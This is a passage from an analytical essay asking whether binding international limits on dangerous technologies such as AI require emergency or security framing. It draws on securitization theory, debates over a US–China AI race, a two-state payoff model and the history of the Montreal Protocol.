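# Whether binding cooperation on global technological risks requires emergency framing

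## What emergency framing and binding cooperation mean

Emergency framing means presenting a problem as a threat to survival, or pointing to a recent disaster, to win consent for measures that governments would otherwise refuse. Scholars and policy institutes disagree about whether states will accept binding limits on a dangerous technology without such framing. Some hold that governments give up freedom of action only when they fear for their survival or have just lived through a catastrophe. Others answer that people built the treaty protecting the ozone layer, the safety rules of civil aviation and the technical running of the internet by ordinary means. The dispute now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because anyone seeking an international agreement on it must decide how to describe the danger.

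Two episodes show why the answer is not obvious. In 1946, a year after atomic bombs destroyed two Japanese cities, the United States proposed an international agency to control atomic energy. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission adopted the proposal's main principles on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, a US government history. Both countries continued their weapons programmes. In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to cut their output of chemicals that destroy ozone, and every UN member state has since joined the treaty.

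The contrast is evidence against the simple view that a more frightening danger brings a firmer agreement. It shows little else, because atomic bombs gave their owners a military advantage that refrigerants and spray-can gases did not. The outcomes may have differed because of the problems themselves rather than how people described them.

### Securitization

The standard account of how a problem becomes a matter of survival comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars whose main statement of the theory is Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998). In their theory, securitization is the process by which an audience accepts that something's survival is threatened and that the threat justifies measures outside ordinary politics.

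Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the parts of the theory. A speaker, usually someone in authority such as a minister, declares that something with a legitimate claim to survive is in mortal danger. This "referent object" is often the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity, an animal species or the climate. The speaker identifies the threat and proposes an extraordinary measure against it, such as the use of force or special powers for the government. An audience, which may be the public or a political or military elite, then accepts or rejects this picture. Until the audience accepts it, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", or, in plainer terms, a security framing.

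The Copenhagen School's theory concerns the act of declaring a threat and leaves aside how large the danger really is. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, as Critical Legal Thinking observes, yet governments have fought wars and built surveillance systems against terrorism while treating road deaths as a fact of life. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) compares declaring a threat to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. Such acts can fail, as in Wæver's own example of Eastern Europe in 1989, when the communist elites lost confidence in themselves and nobody in the leadership was willing to issue the usual call to order.

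E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes the 1998 book on how security framing wins support for emergency measures "beyond rules that would otherwise bind". Governments therefore usually invoke an emergency to escape a rule, whereas those who want emergency framing for a treaty hope it will persuade governments to accept one. The theory doesn't exclude this, since letting foreign inspectors into a weapons laboratory is about as far from ordinary politics as martial law is. But leaders have had much more practice in using security to escape limits on their own actions.

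Scholars also disagree about when securitization has taken place. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver that requires a shared understanding "within a political community". Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, drops the requirements that an audience accept the claim and that the threat be existential. On her account, securitization has taken place when someone declares a threat, the speaker or an agent under the speaker's instructions then changes course, and the speaker justifies the change by the threat. A past government restriction on a chemical, justified by citing a grave danger to health, might therefore count as securitization for Floyd but as ordinary regulation for the Copenhagen School.

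### National securitization, humanity securitization and crisis

"Emergency" can describe several situations that prompt different responses from governments. The political scientist Nathan Sears classified security framing by whose survival is at stake. National securitization presents the state as threatened, usually by a rival, while humanity securitization presents humankind as threatened by the technology or hazard itself. Sears argued that great powers fail to protect humankind when national securitization prevails, according to his dissertation abstract, which appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

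Speeches often mix appeals to humanity's survival with appeals to national security. A president can warn that a technology might end human life, then conclude that his own country must master it first. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, finds the same overlap in nuclear policy, since a war that destroyed civilization would also destroy the state, whose survival is the first aim of national security.

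Macrosecuritization, the broader category, is securitization on behalf of anything larger than a state, such as a civilization or humankind. The term comes from *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009). A large referent object does not guarantee a common cause. During the Cold War, each bloc defended a whole way of life against the other. The Copenhagen School originally expected most securitization to happen between states and similar groups, because such groups easily cast each other as threats, while a speaker for the whole world struggles to find an audience.

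In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object that somebody has to define humanity and choose how to save it, and that powerful states may pass off their own interests as everyone's. They also suspect that a planetary security policy would be national security practice on a larger scale. Wæver (1995) similarly wrote that the concept of security refers to the state and that no comparable tradition exists for anything else.

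A crisis, unlike emergency framing, is a damaging event that changes what governments will accept, however anyone describes it. A shipwreck or a reactor fire can lead to new rules through a technical inquiry in which no one mentions survival. A speaker can also proclaim a threat to survival before anything has gone wrong. Historians who don't distinguish the crisis from the framing can't tell which one influenced the governments involved.

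In ordinary politics, which lies outside all of these, parties argue over a problem, weigh it against other problems and settle it through the usual procedures. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, named a possibility between ordinary politics and security. Riskification presents an issue as a risk to manage through precaution and regulation, without a direct threat or an enemy. Corry distinguishes threats, which cause harm directly, as a hostile army does, from risks, which lie in the conditions that make harm possible, such as poor maintenance or a warming atmosphere. The fitting response to a risk is long-term precaution rather than a single strike. Corry developed the idea to counter writers who held that climate change had already become a security issue.

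The same technology can fall under any of these descriptions, as an invented case shows.

| Mode | What a speaker says about a new method of making viruses | What the speaker asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary politics | It has benefits and costs, and people weigh them differently | A budget, a law, a vote |
| Riskification | Careless laboratories make an accident more likely | Licences, inspections, safety margins |
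| National securitization | A rival army will use it against us | A secret defence programme, export bans |
| Humanity securitization | An epidemic could end civilization, whoever starts it | A worldwide ban with inspectors |
| Appeal to a crisis | An escaped virus has already killed thousands | Rules that would have stopped that escape |

The phrase "existential risk", common in debates about AI, fits none of the rows neatly. It combines the language of risk with the stakes of a threat, and Hobson and Corry criticize the scholars who study such dangers for sliding from one to the other. The measure a speaker proposes is a better guide to the framing than the phrase itself. Someone who warns of extinction and asks for a testing standard is still working within ordinary regulation, while someone who asks states to suspend their normal freedom of action because of the same danger is making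 a securitizing move.

### Senses of "binding"

"Binding" is just as loose a term. In law, a rule binds a state that has consented to it, and a breach makes that state responsible to the others. In practice, a rule binds if states do less of something than they would without it. People also call a rule binding when someone can detect a breach and punish the offender. A rule can be binding only in the legal sense. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The pact was legally binding, but it created no body to punish an aggressor, and Japan, which had signed it, invaded Manchuria in 1931.

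The 1946 dispute over atomic weapons was partly about these different senses of "binding". The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a legal prohibition that would ban atomic weapons and require the destruction of existing stocks, as Smith (1946) relayed in a US diplomatic telegram. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, insisted on enforcement, with no national veto over the punishment of violations. Each side could therefore say that it wanted a binding agreement and that the other did not.

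As a working definition, a binding limit is a restriction on conduct that states are legally obliged to keep, or that they keep because breaking it would do them too much harm. The second case includes rules that no treaty requires. For example, a country that abandons a shared technical standard may cut itself off from everyone who still uses it, and that risk often deters countries from leaving.

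How much enforcement a rule needs depends on what the parties could gain by breaking it. In a coordination problem, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, each party wants to follow the common rule once the others do. In a cooperation problem, each party gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it, as a fishing fleet does when it exceeds its quota. Success with a coordination problem is therefore weak evidence that states will keep to a limit they would gain by evading.

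### Three claims

Arguments for emergency framing tend to conflate claims that need different evidence. The strongest, the necessity claim, holds that states do not accept binding limits on a dangerous technology unless emergency framing comes first. On this claim, the chance of a binding limit without emergency framing is zero, or too small to plan on.

The more modest advantage claim is that agreement can come about by ordinary means, but emergency framing makes it come sooner or go deeper. Buzan made a similar argument in the debate over whether to treat environmental damage as a security issue. In a passage that Wæver quotes, he wrote that the idea of national security has "enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization", and that environmental dangers may call for mobilization on that scale.

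According to the obstruction claim, emergency framing makes agreement less likely. Wæver collected several such warnings from the same debate. Richard Moss feared that talk of security would call up centralized state responses, which suit an invasion but not a global environmental problem. Daniel Deudney feared the "us" and "them" thinking that comes with nationalism. Buzan explained the appeal of the security label but leaned towards treating the environment as part of economic policy, so that producers and consumers would have to count the damage among their costs.

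The necessity claim and the obstruction claim cannot both be true of the same kind of framing, because if agreement has no chance without that framing, adding it cannot lower the chance. But humanity securitization might be necessary for agreement while national securitization obstructs it. Evidence about "emergency framing" in general is therefore of limited use unless we know which kind a government used.

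### What a counterexample has to show

The necessity claim is a universal statement, so a single case can refute it. The case must meet three conditions.

Cooperation counts as binding only if the record shows that its limits made governments or firms give up something they would otherwise have kept, whether out of legal duty or because the consequences of a breach would have been too severe. A signature alone is not enough, and neither is a treaty that asks states to do what they already intended.

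A case refutes the necessity claim only if no security framing preceded the limits. A case still counts if a few activists spoke of catastrophe but did not sway the governments that accepted the limits, though a case with no such talk is safer because it would also satisfy Floyd's looser definition. Officials who describe an agreement years later as the rescue of the planet tell us little about why their predecessors signed it. Many people who hold the necessity claim would accept a disaster in place of a security frame, so a case that followed a disaster refutes only the narrow version of their claim. To refute the wide version, the case must also not involve a crisis that made the limits possible.

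The precedent must involve a problem hard enough to compare with AI. Restraint on AI is a cooperation problem because states that see a military or commercial lead in it would gain by continuing while others stopped, and a rule about software may be difficult to verify. A precedent in which everyone benefited from complying would not show that binding cooperation is possible without emergency framing in a case like this. This condition is the easiest to abuse, because a defender of the necessity claim can always find one more respect in which AI is harder. Anyone testing the claim must therefore choose which features to compare before looking at the outcomes. The relevant features are what a party would gain by cheating, how easily others would notice, how many parties must agree, and what they give up by complying.

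A case that met all these conditions would disprove the necessity claim but not the advantage claim. Suppose that governments opened a hundred negotiations of equal difficulty, half with emergency framing and half without, and that thirty of the framed negotiations and five of the unframed ones produced binding limits. The five would prove that agreement is possible without emergency framing, but a diplomat would still be wise to use it because it raises the chance of success from 10 to 60 percent. If the two figures were reversed, the diplomat should avoid emergency framing, and the necessity claim would still be false. A single success without emergency framing also cannot show how the same negotiation would have gone with it. The framing might have brought agreement years earlier or led the parties to abandon the talks.

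## Why a security frame might be needed and why it might prevent agreement

The argument that binding cooperation requires emergency framing starts from the fact that a limit hurts a few people a lot and helps everyone else a little. Suppose that a treaty banning an industrial process would cost one company $100 million and save each of 50 million people $5. The public would gain two and a half times as much as the company lost. But the company will spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists to protect its $100 million, while hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $5. An army that would lose a weapons programme has a similar reason to resist.

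Those who would lose from a limit can often block it. A legislature may refuse to ratify the treaty, a defence ministry may refuse to admit inspectors, and an industry may withhold technical information that the negotiators need. A government that dislikes the result can stay out. Opponents need to succeed at only one of these points.

In ordinary politics, supporters of an agreement must bargain with its opponents or outvote them. According to the necessity claim, neither works when opponents stand to lose enough, and only a threat to the survival of the country or of humankind gives leaders the authority to override objections about a company's profits or an army's plans. In the version of the argument from Chatham House, a London policy institute, a crisis gives leaders this authority. Belfield (2023) was more cautious in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to the political scientist. He wrote that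 securitization may be important or even necessary for international cooperation, but that it can also justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies.

This argument explains why limits are hard to win, but it doesn't show that fear is the only way to win them. Governments can compensate those a limit would hurt, phase it in over several years, or enlist companies that would profit from selling a substitute. Opponents can also appeal to survival. When told that a weapon threatens humankind, an army can reply that the country needs it for defense against an enemy.

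### Sears's theory of macrosecuritization failure

Nathan Sears built his theory around this contest between warnings. In his doctoral dissertation, he asked why states so often fail to act against dangers to all humankind, an outcome he called macrosecuritization failure. It occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard declares that humanity's survival is in danger and proposes extraordinary action that could save it, but states do too little to remove the danger.

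In Sears's theory, great powers decide the outcome because no world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf and then act on it. If the great powers agree that a danger to humankind takes precedence over their other concerns, they can act together or press smaller states to follow, but nobody can force them to agree. According to Belfield, Sears counted the United States, Russia and China as today's great powers because each has the means to destroy humanity.

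Sears proposed three variables to explain whether humanity securitization or national securitization prevails among the great powers:

- **The stability of the distribution of power.** When one state seems likely to overtake another, leaders have more reason to fear being the one that holds back.
- **Domestic actors who speak security.** Scientists, armed forces and companies compete to persuade the government, and the outcome depends on their interests and their influence over it.
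- **Leaders' beliefs about threats.** Two presidents who receive the same briefing may disagree about whether the weapon or the rival is the greater danger.

These variables can reinforce one another. If a rival seems about to pull ahead with a new weapon, warnings from the country's own weapons laboratories become more persuasive, especially to a leader who already distrusts the rival. Sears writes in the abstract that macrosecuritization fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

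In *Existential Security* (2020), Sears proposed a security policy centered on the survival of humankind, and he warned that treating threats to that survival as national security issues could make them worse. But he claimed only that humanity securitization can open space for agreement among the great powers, which would still have to negotiate the terms.

One of the theory's two weaknesses is that its central cause, consensus, is hard to separate from its effect. If consensus means that the great powers agree to take extraordinary action, it is hardly surprising that they fail to take such action without it. The three variables reduce this problem, because a historian can examine the balance of power or a leader's private papers without first knowing how the negotiation ended.

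The other weakness is that leaders may talk about national survival because they are already rivals, in which case changing their language would alter little. Sears allows for this possibility by including the distribution of power. Showing that framing matters in its own right would require cases with a similar balance of power but a different prevailing framing. His own cases are few and open to dispute. Belfield, for example, asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale.

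### Putting humankind in the place of the state

Sears's proposal depends on separating security language from rivalry between states. Wæver shared Deudney's worry about "us-and-them" thinking. As Hobson and Corry recount, he criticized scholars who wanted to treat the environment, poverty and gender equality as security matters without asking how such thinking would affect those fields. People who hear of a threat tend to ask who is behind it. Everyone may be responsible for pollution, but security language makes it easier to blame a foreign government.

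*A Well-Intentioned Curse*, an E-International Relations essay, similarly argues that describing climate change as a security issue turned it into a matter for states pursuing their national interests and so discouraged wider action. It recommends returning the issue to civil debate. But governments had economic reasons to avoid cutting emissions before anyone called climate change a security threat, so slow progress alone is weak evidence that the framing was to blame.

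A defender of Sears can reply that humanity securitization does not cast any nation as an enemy. Dropping security language would also leave it to those who already use it on behalf of the state. Lewis-Jones argues in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* that the securitization of humanity can succeed only if it overwhelms the securitization of nuclear deterrence. If he is right, generals would keep talking about national survival even if others stopped talking about human survival.

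This reply works better for dangers that nobody owns, such as an asteroid, than for those that have an owner, such as a laboratory or an AI system. A warning about a technology can easily become a warning about the foreigners who have it.

More fundamentally, Hobson and Corry doubt Sears's assumption that security has the same logic whatever it protects, so that humankind could simply take the place of the state. They trace this logic to the institutions of "national security" that began to replace ministries of war around 1940, above all in the United States. The Copenhagen School modelled its theory on the practices that grew up around those institutions, including secrecy, exceptional powers and a sovereign's decisions about when to use them. Hobson and Corry fear that a planetary version would tacitly introduce the idea of a world state. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "Vulnerable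 World Hypothesis" as a sign that embracing security uncritically may lead to surveillance of the whole planet and policing that acts before any crime.

Sears conceded part of this in a 2020 message that Belfield quotes. He wrote that his own work was guilty of "papering-over difference" to create a single humanity, and that setting a global priority demands "a truly global discussion". But he also argued that if national survival now depends on the survival of humankind, protecting humankind becomes part of each government's existing duty and needs no world state. An agreement can also be much narrower than Bostrom's scheme, with inspectors visiting a few dozen declared sites instead of surveillance of the whole planet.

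During the Cold War, the contest between the two blocs often restrained rivalries within each of them. The researcher Gideon Futerman suggests that fear of a common technological danger could likewise make national rivalries secondary. The Cold War precedent supports the idea that a larger security concern can restrain smaller rivalries. But each bloc united against the other, and humankind has no opposing bloc, so Hobson and Corry could still reply that this restraint depended on having an enemy.

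### Predicting a race and causing one

For AI, the dispute has centred on the claim that the United States is in a race for survival with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected AI research to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and argued that it would give the country that had it a decisive military advantage. He urged the United States to stay well ahead so that it could use part of that lead to work on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

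Futerman replied in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the dangerous world he claimed to describe. By Futerman's count, *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to an "existential race" with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humankind. These counts show whom Aschenbrenner wanted to protect and from whom, but not whether his essays changed anyone's policy. Futerman claims only that the essays could do so.

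Futerman's more important argument is about the lead. The government would have to build it by convincing officials and the public that national survival depended on staying ahead, and then persuade them that it was acceptable to slow down and use the lead for safety. Futerman doubts that a security establishment can reverse itself in this way. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb, continued after the German bomb project had failed. During the Cold War, American officials wrongly believed that they were behind the Soviet Union in missiles.

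Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that Aschenbrenner's plan needs several other things to go right. China would have to refrain from a preventive attack while the United States pulled ahead, and then accept American terms. American leaders would have to care about a safety regime once they held the advantage. An American monopoly could also give a dictator at home the same powers that Aschenbrenner feared in foreign hands.

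Aschenbrenner's side can reply that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it, and a country that avoids the subject may lose. Rendall and colleagues accept that his fear of permanent totalitarian rule was reasonable. Futerman concedes that the US government may find a national framing easier to accept than a humanity framing, and he has some sympathy for the objection that little time remains for global diplomacy. He responds that a temporary pause could allow more time, and that the plan for international control of atomic energy took only about a year to draft and negotiate. That plan failed, so the example also weakens his case.

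Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* raises a different worry, that people will build policy around national security because they believe everyone else is about to do so. It appeared a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed that great powers deter one another from building destabilizing AI by threatening sabotage. Leicht uses "securitization" to mean moving AI development, or decisions about it, from civilian and commercial hands into the national security establishment. This is close to national securitization, so his argument mostly does not apply to humanity securitization.

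In Leicht's account, prominent companies and writers predict that the security establishment will take over AI. Policy organizations want to be useful under the arrangements they expect, so they rewrite their proposals in security terms. Money and attention follow, and officials see a growing body of security-minded policy. This makes the takeover more likely without anyone having to decide that it is a good idea.

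Many of those making the prediction also stand to gain from it. Large AI companies could build government relationships that newcomers can't match, and defence firms could win contracts. Safety advocates might find Republicans more willing to regulate a strategic weapon than a consumer product. Leicht suspects that others say "securitization" when they only mean that AI will be a very big deal.

He lists several harms that could follow. Secrecy would weaken outside experts and democratic oversight, and would be hard to undo once contracts and classified programmes were in place. Unequal access to advanced AI could provoke conflict between states, and military competition would encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Government control could damage the commercial competition that had put American companies ahead.

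In early 2025, Leicht found few signs of a takeover. Defence spending on AI was small, and President Trump had presented a $500 billion private investment in computing almost entirely as a civilian project. Later evidence is mixed. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but note that his administration loosened controls on advanced chip exports to China, which a government convinced it was racing for survival would be unlikely to do. They find no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, though it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting on a race.

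*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which tries to classify forms of AI by their geopolitical importance, counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as securitization that has already succeeded, whereas Leicht thought national securitization was still largely a prophecy. The motives of people who predict securitization also don't make them wrong, since even a defence contractor can give an accurate warning. Leicht accepts that an external shock could bring in the security establishment, and that some level of AI capability would make government intervention nearly unavoidable. He calls support for securitization reasonable and objects mainly to treating securitization as inevitable.

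Leicht would prefer to leave AI to commercial development under civilian regulation for longer. He doesn't claim that this would lead rival states to accept a binding limit, and companies would still compete to be first. So even if he is right to oppose national securitization, binding cooperation might still require emergency framing.

### Warnings that arrive too early or too late

A security frame can also fail because it comes too late. Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to explain why states adopted nuclear weapons and have kept them. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humankind. Leading scientists called for international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it.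 By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built alliances and military plans around the weapons, which made them hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows enough about its effects to see the need.

The second part of Rendall's explanation is that each generation enjoys most of the benefit of nuclear deterrence and passes much of the danger on to the next, which then faces the same incentives. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent but would make one far worse if deterrence ever failed. If the chance of failure were 1 percent a year, a leader who serves for four years would face a risk of about 4 percent and might find that acceptable. The risk would grow to about 63 percent over a century and about 95 percent over three centuries.

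Survey evidence suggests that people rarely make this calculation consciously. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, but few named it among their country's main problems. A 1986 study of American opinion, which Rendall cites, found that this was because people thought of nuclear war as far in the future and felt they could do nothing about it. So an audience can accept that a threat is existential and still not demand action. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) similarly concludes that officials tend to "eternalize" nuclear weapons and climate change, treating them as lasting conditions.

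This is a problem for anyone who relies on humanity securitization, because few people believe the warning before a technology is in wide use, and too many depend on the technology afterwards. National securitization makes the problem worse, but Rendall's mechanism could operate without it, since a technology with no military value can also become indispensable before its dangers are plain.

One reply is that the early period also offers opportunities. Futerman points out that the United States already had the bomb when it proposed international control, and the Soviet Union would not renounce its own programme while the Americans kept theirs. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so no state would have to surrender it. A government might also be willing to forgo a very expensive race it is not sure of winning. Riskification may suit this stage better than a security frame, because precaution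 doesn't require people to agree that disaster is near.

The danger from AI may also be shorter-lived than the danger from nuclear weapons. If engineers could make superintelligence permanently safe, humanity would face one dangerous period instead of an endless series of small risks. Rendall doubts it would be so simple. Making AI safe may be a long and messy process, and a system that is safe at first may not stay safe. Each further step in developing AI could then look profitable and only slightly dangerous, as nuclear deterrence does to each generation of leaders.

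### A two-state example

A small model can show why these writers disagree so much about security language. In it, two states can each adopt a limit on a dangerous technology. A state that adopts the limit loses 4 units of whatever its leaders care about. Each limit adopted also makes the world safer, which is worth 3 units to each of the two states.

If both states adopt the limit, each gains 3 from its own restraint and 3 from the other's, loses 4, and ends up with 2. If only one adopts it, that state gets 3 minus 4, or -1, while the other gets 3. If neither does, both get 0. Each state does better by refusing, whether the other adopts the limit (3 rather than 2) or not (0 rather than -1). The states therefore face a cooperation problem in which both refuse and get 0, although joint restraint would give each of them 2.

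The table gives the results for this basic case and for four changes to it.

| Version | Each state, if both limit | The only state to limit | The only state to refuse | Each state, if neither limits | What a state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 2 | -1 | 3 | 0 | Refuses |
| Penalty of 2 | 2 | -1 | 1 | 0 | Limits if it expects the other to |
| Penalty of 2, plus rivalry | 2 | -4 | 4 | 0 | Refuses |
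| Limit worth 5, no penalty or rivalry | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | Limits |
| Limit worth 5, plus rivalry | 6 | -2 | 8 | 0 | Refuses |

In the second row, a state that stays out while the other joins incurs a penalty of 2, perhaps because a trade measure shuts its goods out of the other's market. Staying out now yields 1, compared with 2 for joining, so neither state wants to leave once both have joined. But a lone limiter still gets -1, so neither wants to join first. The penalty has turned a cooperation problem into a coordination problem, which the states can solve by reassuring each other. In this example, a state should join if it thinks the other is more likely than not to join.

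The third row keeps the penalty and adds rivalry. A state that refuses while the other holds back now gains 3 in power or prestige, and the other loses 3. The sole refuser gets 4 in total, twice what it would get from joint restraint, so it again does better by defecting. Joint restraint would be stable only if the penalty exceeded 4, compared with 1 without the rivalry. The states would also need more trust. With a penalty of 5, for instance, a state should join only if it thinks the other is more than 80 percent likely to join, because it now loses so much if it holds back alone.

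The fourth row has no penalty and no rivalry, but leaders now value each limit at 5 instead of 3. A state that limits alone gets 1, which is better than 0, so it will act whatever the other does. The states hardly need a treaty, which is the result that advocates of humanity securitization hope for. The last row adds the same rivalry to this favourable case. A state now gets 8 if it refuses while the other limits, 6 if both limit, and -2 if it limits alone. Both states value the limits as highly as before, but the incentive to refuse has returned because their fear of what Sears calls "the Other" outweighs their fear of the technology.

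In all five rows, joint restraint holds when the value of a limit to the state adopting it, plus any penalty for staying out, exceeds the state's losses from the limit plus its gain from being the only one to refuse. This rule omits several features of real rivalries. States meet again and can punish each other later, they may be unable to see whether the other has complied, and the size of the rivalry gain can vary. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports on a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

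Framing can affect the payoffs in this example because they are what leaders believe they will gain or lose. National securitization adds to the perceived gain from refusing alone. Humanity securitization raises the value of the limit, and it may also shrink the rivalry gain, since a state has little reason to be first with a technology that would kill the winner too. The rivalry gain may shrink only a little when distrust is deep. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

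A speech that mixes the two framings can be worse for agreement than no speech. Suppose a president's warning raises the value of a limit from 3 to 5 but also creates the rivalry gain of 3. Before the speech, any penalty above 1 would have kept both states in an agreement. Afterwards, the penalty must exceed 2, even though both governments take the danger more seriously. A trade measure or a cheaper substitute for the banned technology could bring agreement closer without any talk of survival. Whether an emergency frame helps or hinders agreement depends on which of these payoffs it changes and by how much.

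## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, included a trade measure from the start, and cheap substitutes for the chemicals it restricted soon followed. Opponents of the claim that binding cooperation requires emergency framing often cite the treaty, but supporters can cite it too, because British scientists had reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years before the signing. Which side the treaty supports largely depends on what governments had agreed before they heard of the hole and how much it influenced them afterwards.

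The ozone layer is a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Manufacturers first adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of industrial chemicals, as refrigerants because the alternatives were flammable or toxic. By the 1970s, the main use of CFCs was as a propellant in spray cans.

### The years before the hole

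In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The molecules are stable enough to reach the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine sets off a chain of reactions that destroys ozone without using up the chlorine, so a small amount can do great damage. Researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer only three years earlier.

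Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss caused by CFCs, and an executive of DuPont, the world's largest producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". The legal scholar Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Americans still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977, Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health. The agency banned most CFC propellants the next year, and American production of CFCs for aerosols fell by nearly 95 percent. Sunstein thinks people responded so readily because skin cancer is easy to picture and spray cans are easy to give up.

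The European Community refused to follow. The public there was mostly indifferent, and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large producer whose exports earned the country foreign currency. The US government's enthusiasm also faded after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980. In 1982, members of the American delegation to the early talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

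The United States changed course again in 1983 and, with Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland, proposed a worldwide ban on nonessential CFC sprays. This would have cost Americans almost nothing, since they already had such a ban. The talks remained deadlocked through 1984. In March 1985, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. The conference also asked the UN Environment Programme to organize negotiations on a CFC protocol, for signature in 1987 if possible.

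Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole in May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference. Springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 percent since measurements began in 1957. Governments had therefore set a timetable for a protocol before the hole was reported, though they had set many such timetables without meeting them.

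### How much the hole mattered in Montreal

Serious bargaining began in December 1986. The United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95 percent, and the European Community offered a freeze. On 16 September 1987, delegates in Montreal settled on a compromise under which industrial countries would hold their CFC use at its 1986 level and then halve it by 1998. They also agreed to freeze the use of three halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers, from 1992.

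Scientists had not yet established what caused the hole. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, and others suspected air currents or the solar cycle. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew into the hole from southern Chile and found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide, a by-product of the destruction, was highest. The scientists announced their first results about two weeks after the signing.

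Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* that the Antarctic ozone hole played little part in the talks. Delegates worked from computer models of slow global depletion, none of which had predicted a hole. Since nobody could say whether CFCs had caused the hole, it was a poor argument to use with a sceptical opponent.

The political scientist Karen Litfin accepted that the delegates set the hole aside, but argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that it changed what counted as prudent. Until 1985, a government could present waiting for better evidence as the cautious choice. After a large share of the ozone over a continent vanished without warning, waiting looked reckless, even though scientists were if anything less certain than before. James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner, whose study of British policy Sunstein quotes, went further, writing that the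 discovery "dramatically transformed the politics of the international negotiations".

Benedick and Litfin could both be right, because he describes what delegates argued about and she describes why some arguments had become more persuasive. A better test is whether governments changed their positions in ways that only the ozone hole can explain.

Britain is the hardest case for Litfin to explain. British scientists had found the hole, yet their government kept resisting deep cuts until the end of the Montreal talks. ICI's commercial position explains this better than any view of what was prudent. Evidently, the discovery of the hole was not enough to persuade a government that expected to lose from a limit.

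The evidence from American policy is more mixed. The EPA favoured strong controls, but the White House budget office was doubtful. Benedick credited the breakthrough to a cost-benefit study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers. The study found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even by industry's estimate. The argument depended on gradual ozone loss over inhabited regions, so it would have worked without the ozone hole.

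The hole may have mattered more in Congress. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan to seek an immediate freeze on the chemicals, a prompt cut of at least half, and then their virtual elimination. DuPont also endorsed an international freeze after the discovery, though it denied any imminent danger. But a 1986 assessment led by NASA had warned that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses, and chemical companies were making progress with substitutes. All this happened within about two years, so nobody can say how much pressure the hole added.

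Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, explains the size of the cut without appealing to an emergency. He gives most of the credit to a group of activist American officials who took an extreme position and kept to it through months of opposition at home and abroad. The 50 percent figure lay between their demand and the European offer, and the models of the time suggested it would prevent most of the damage.

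### A danger to health or a threat to survival

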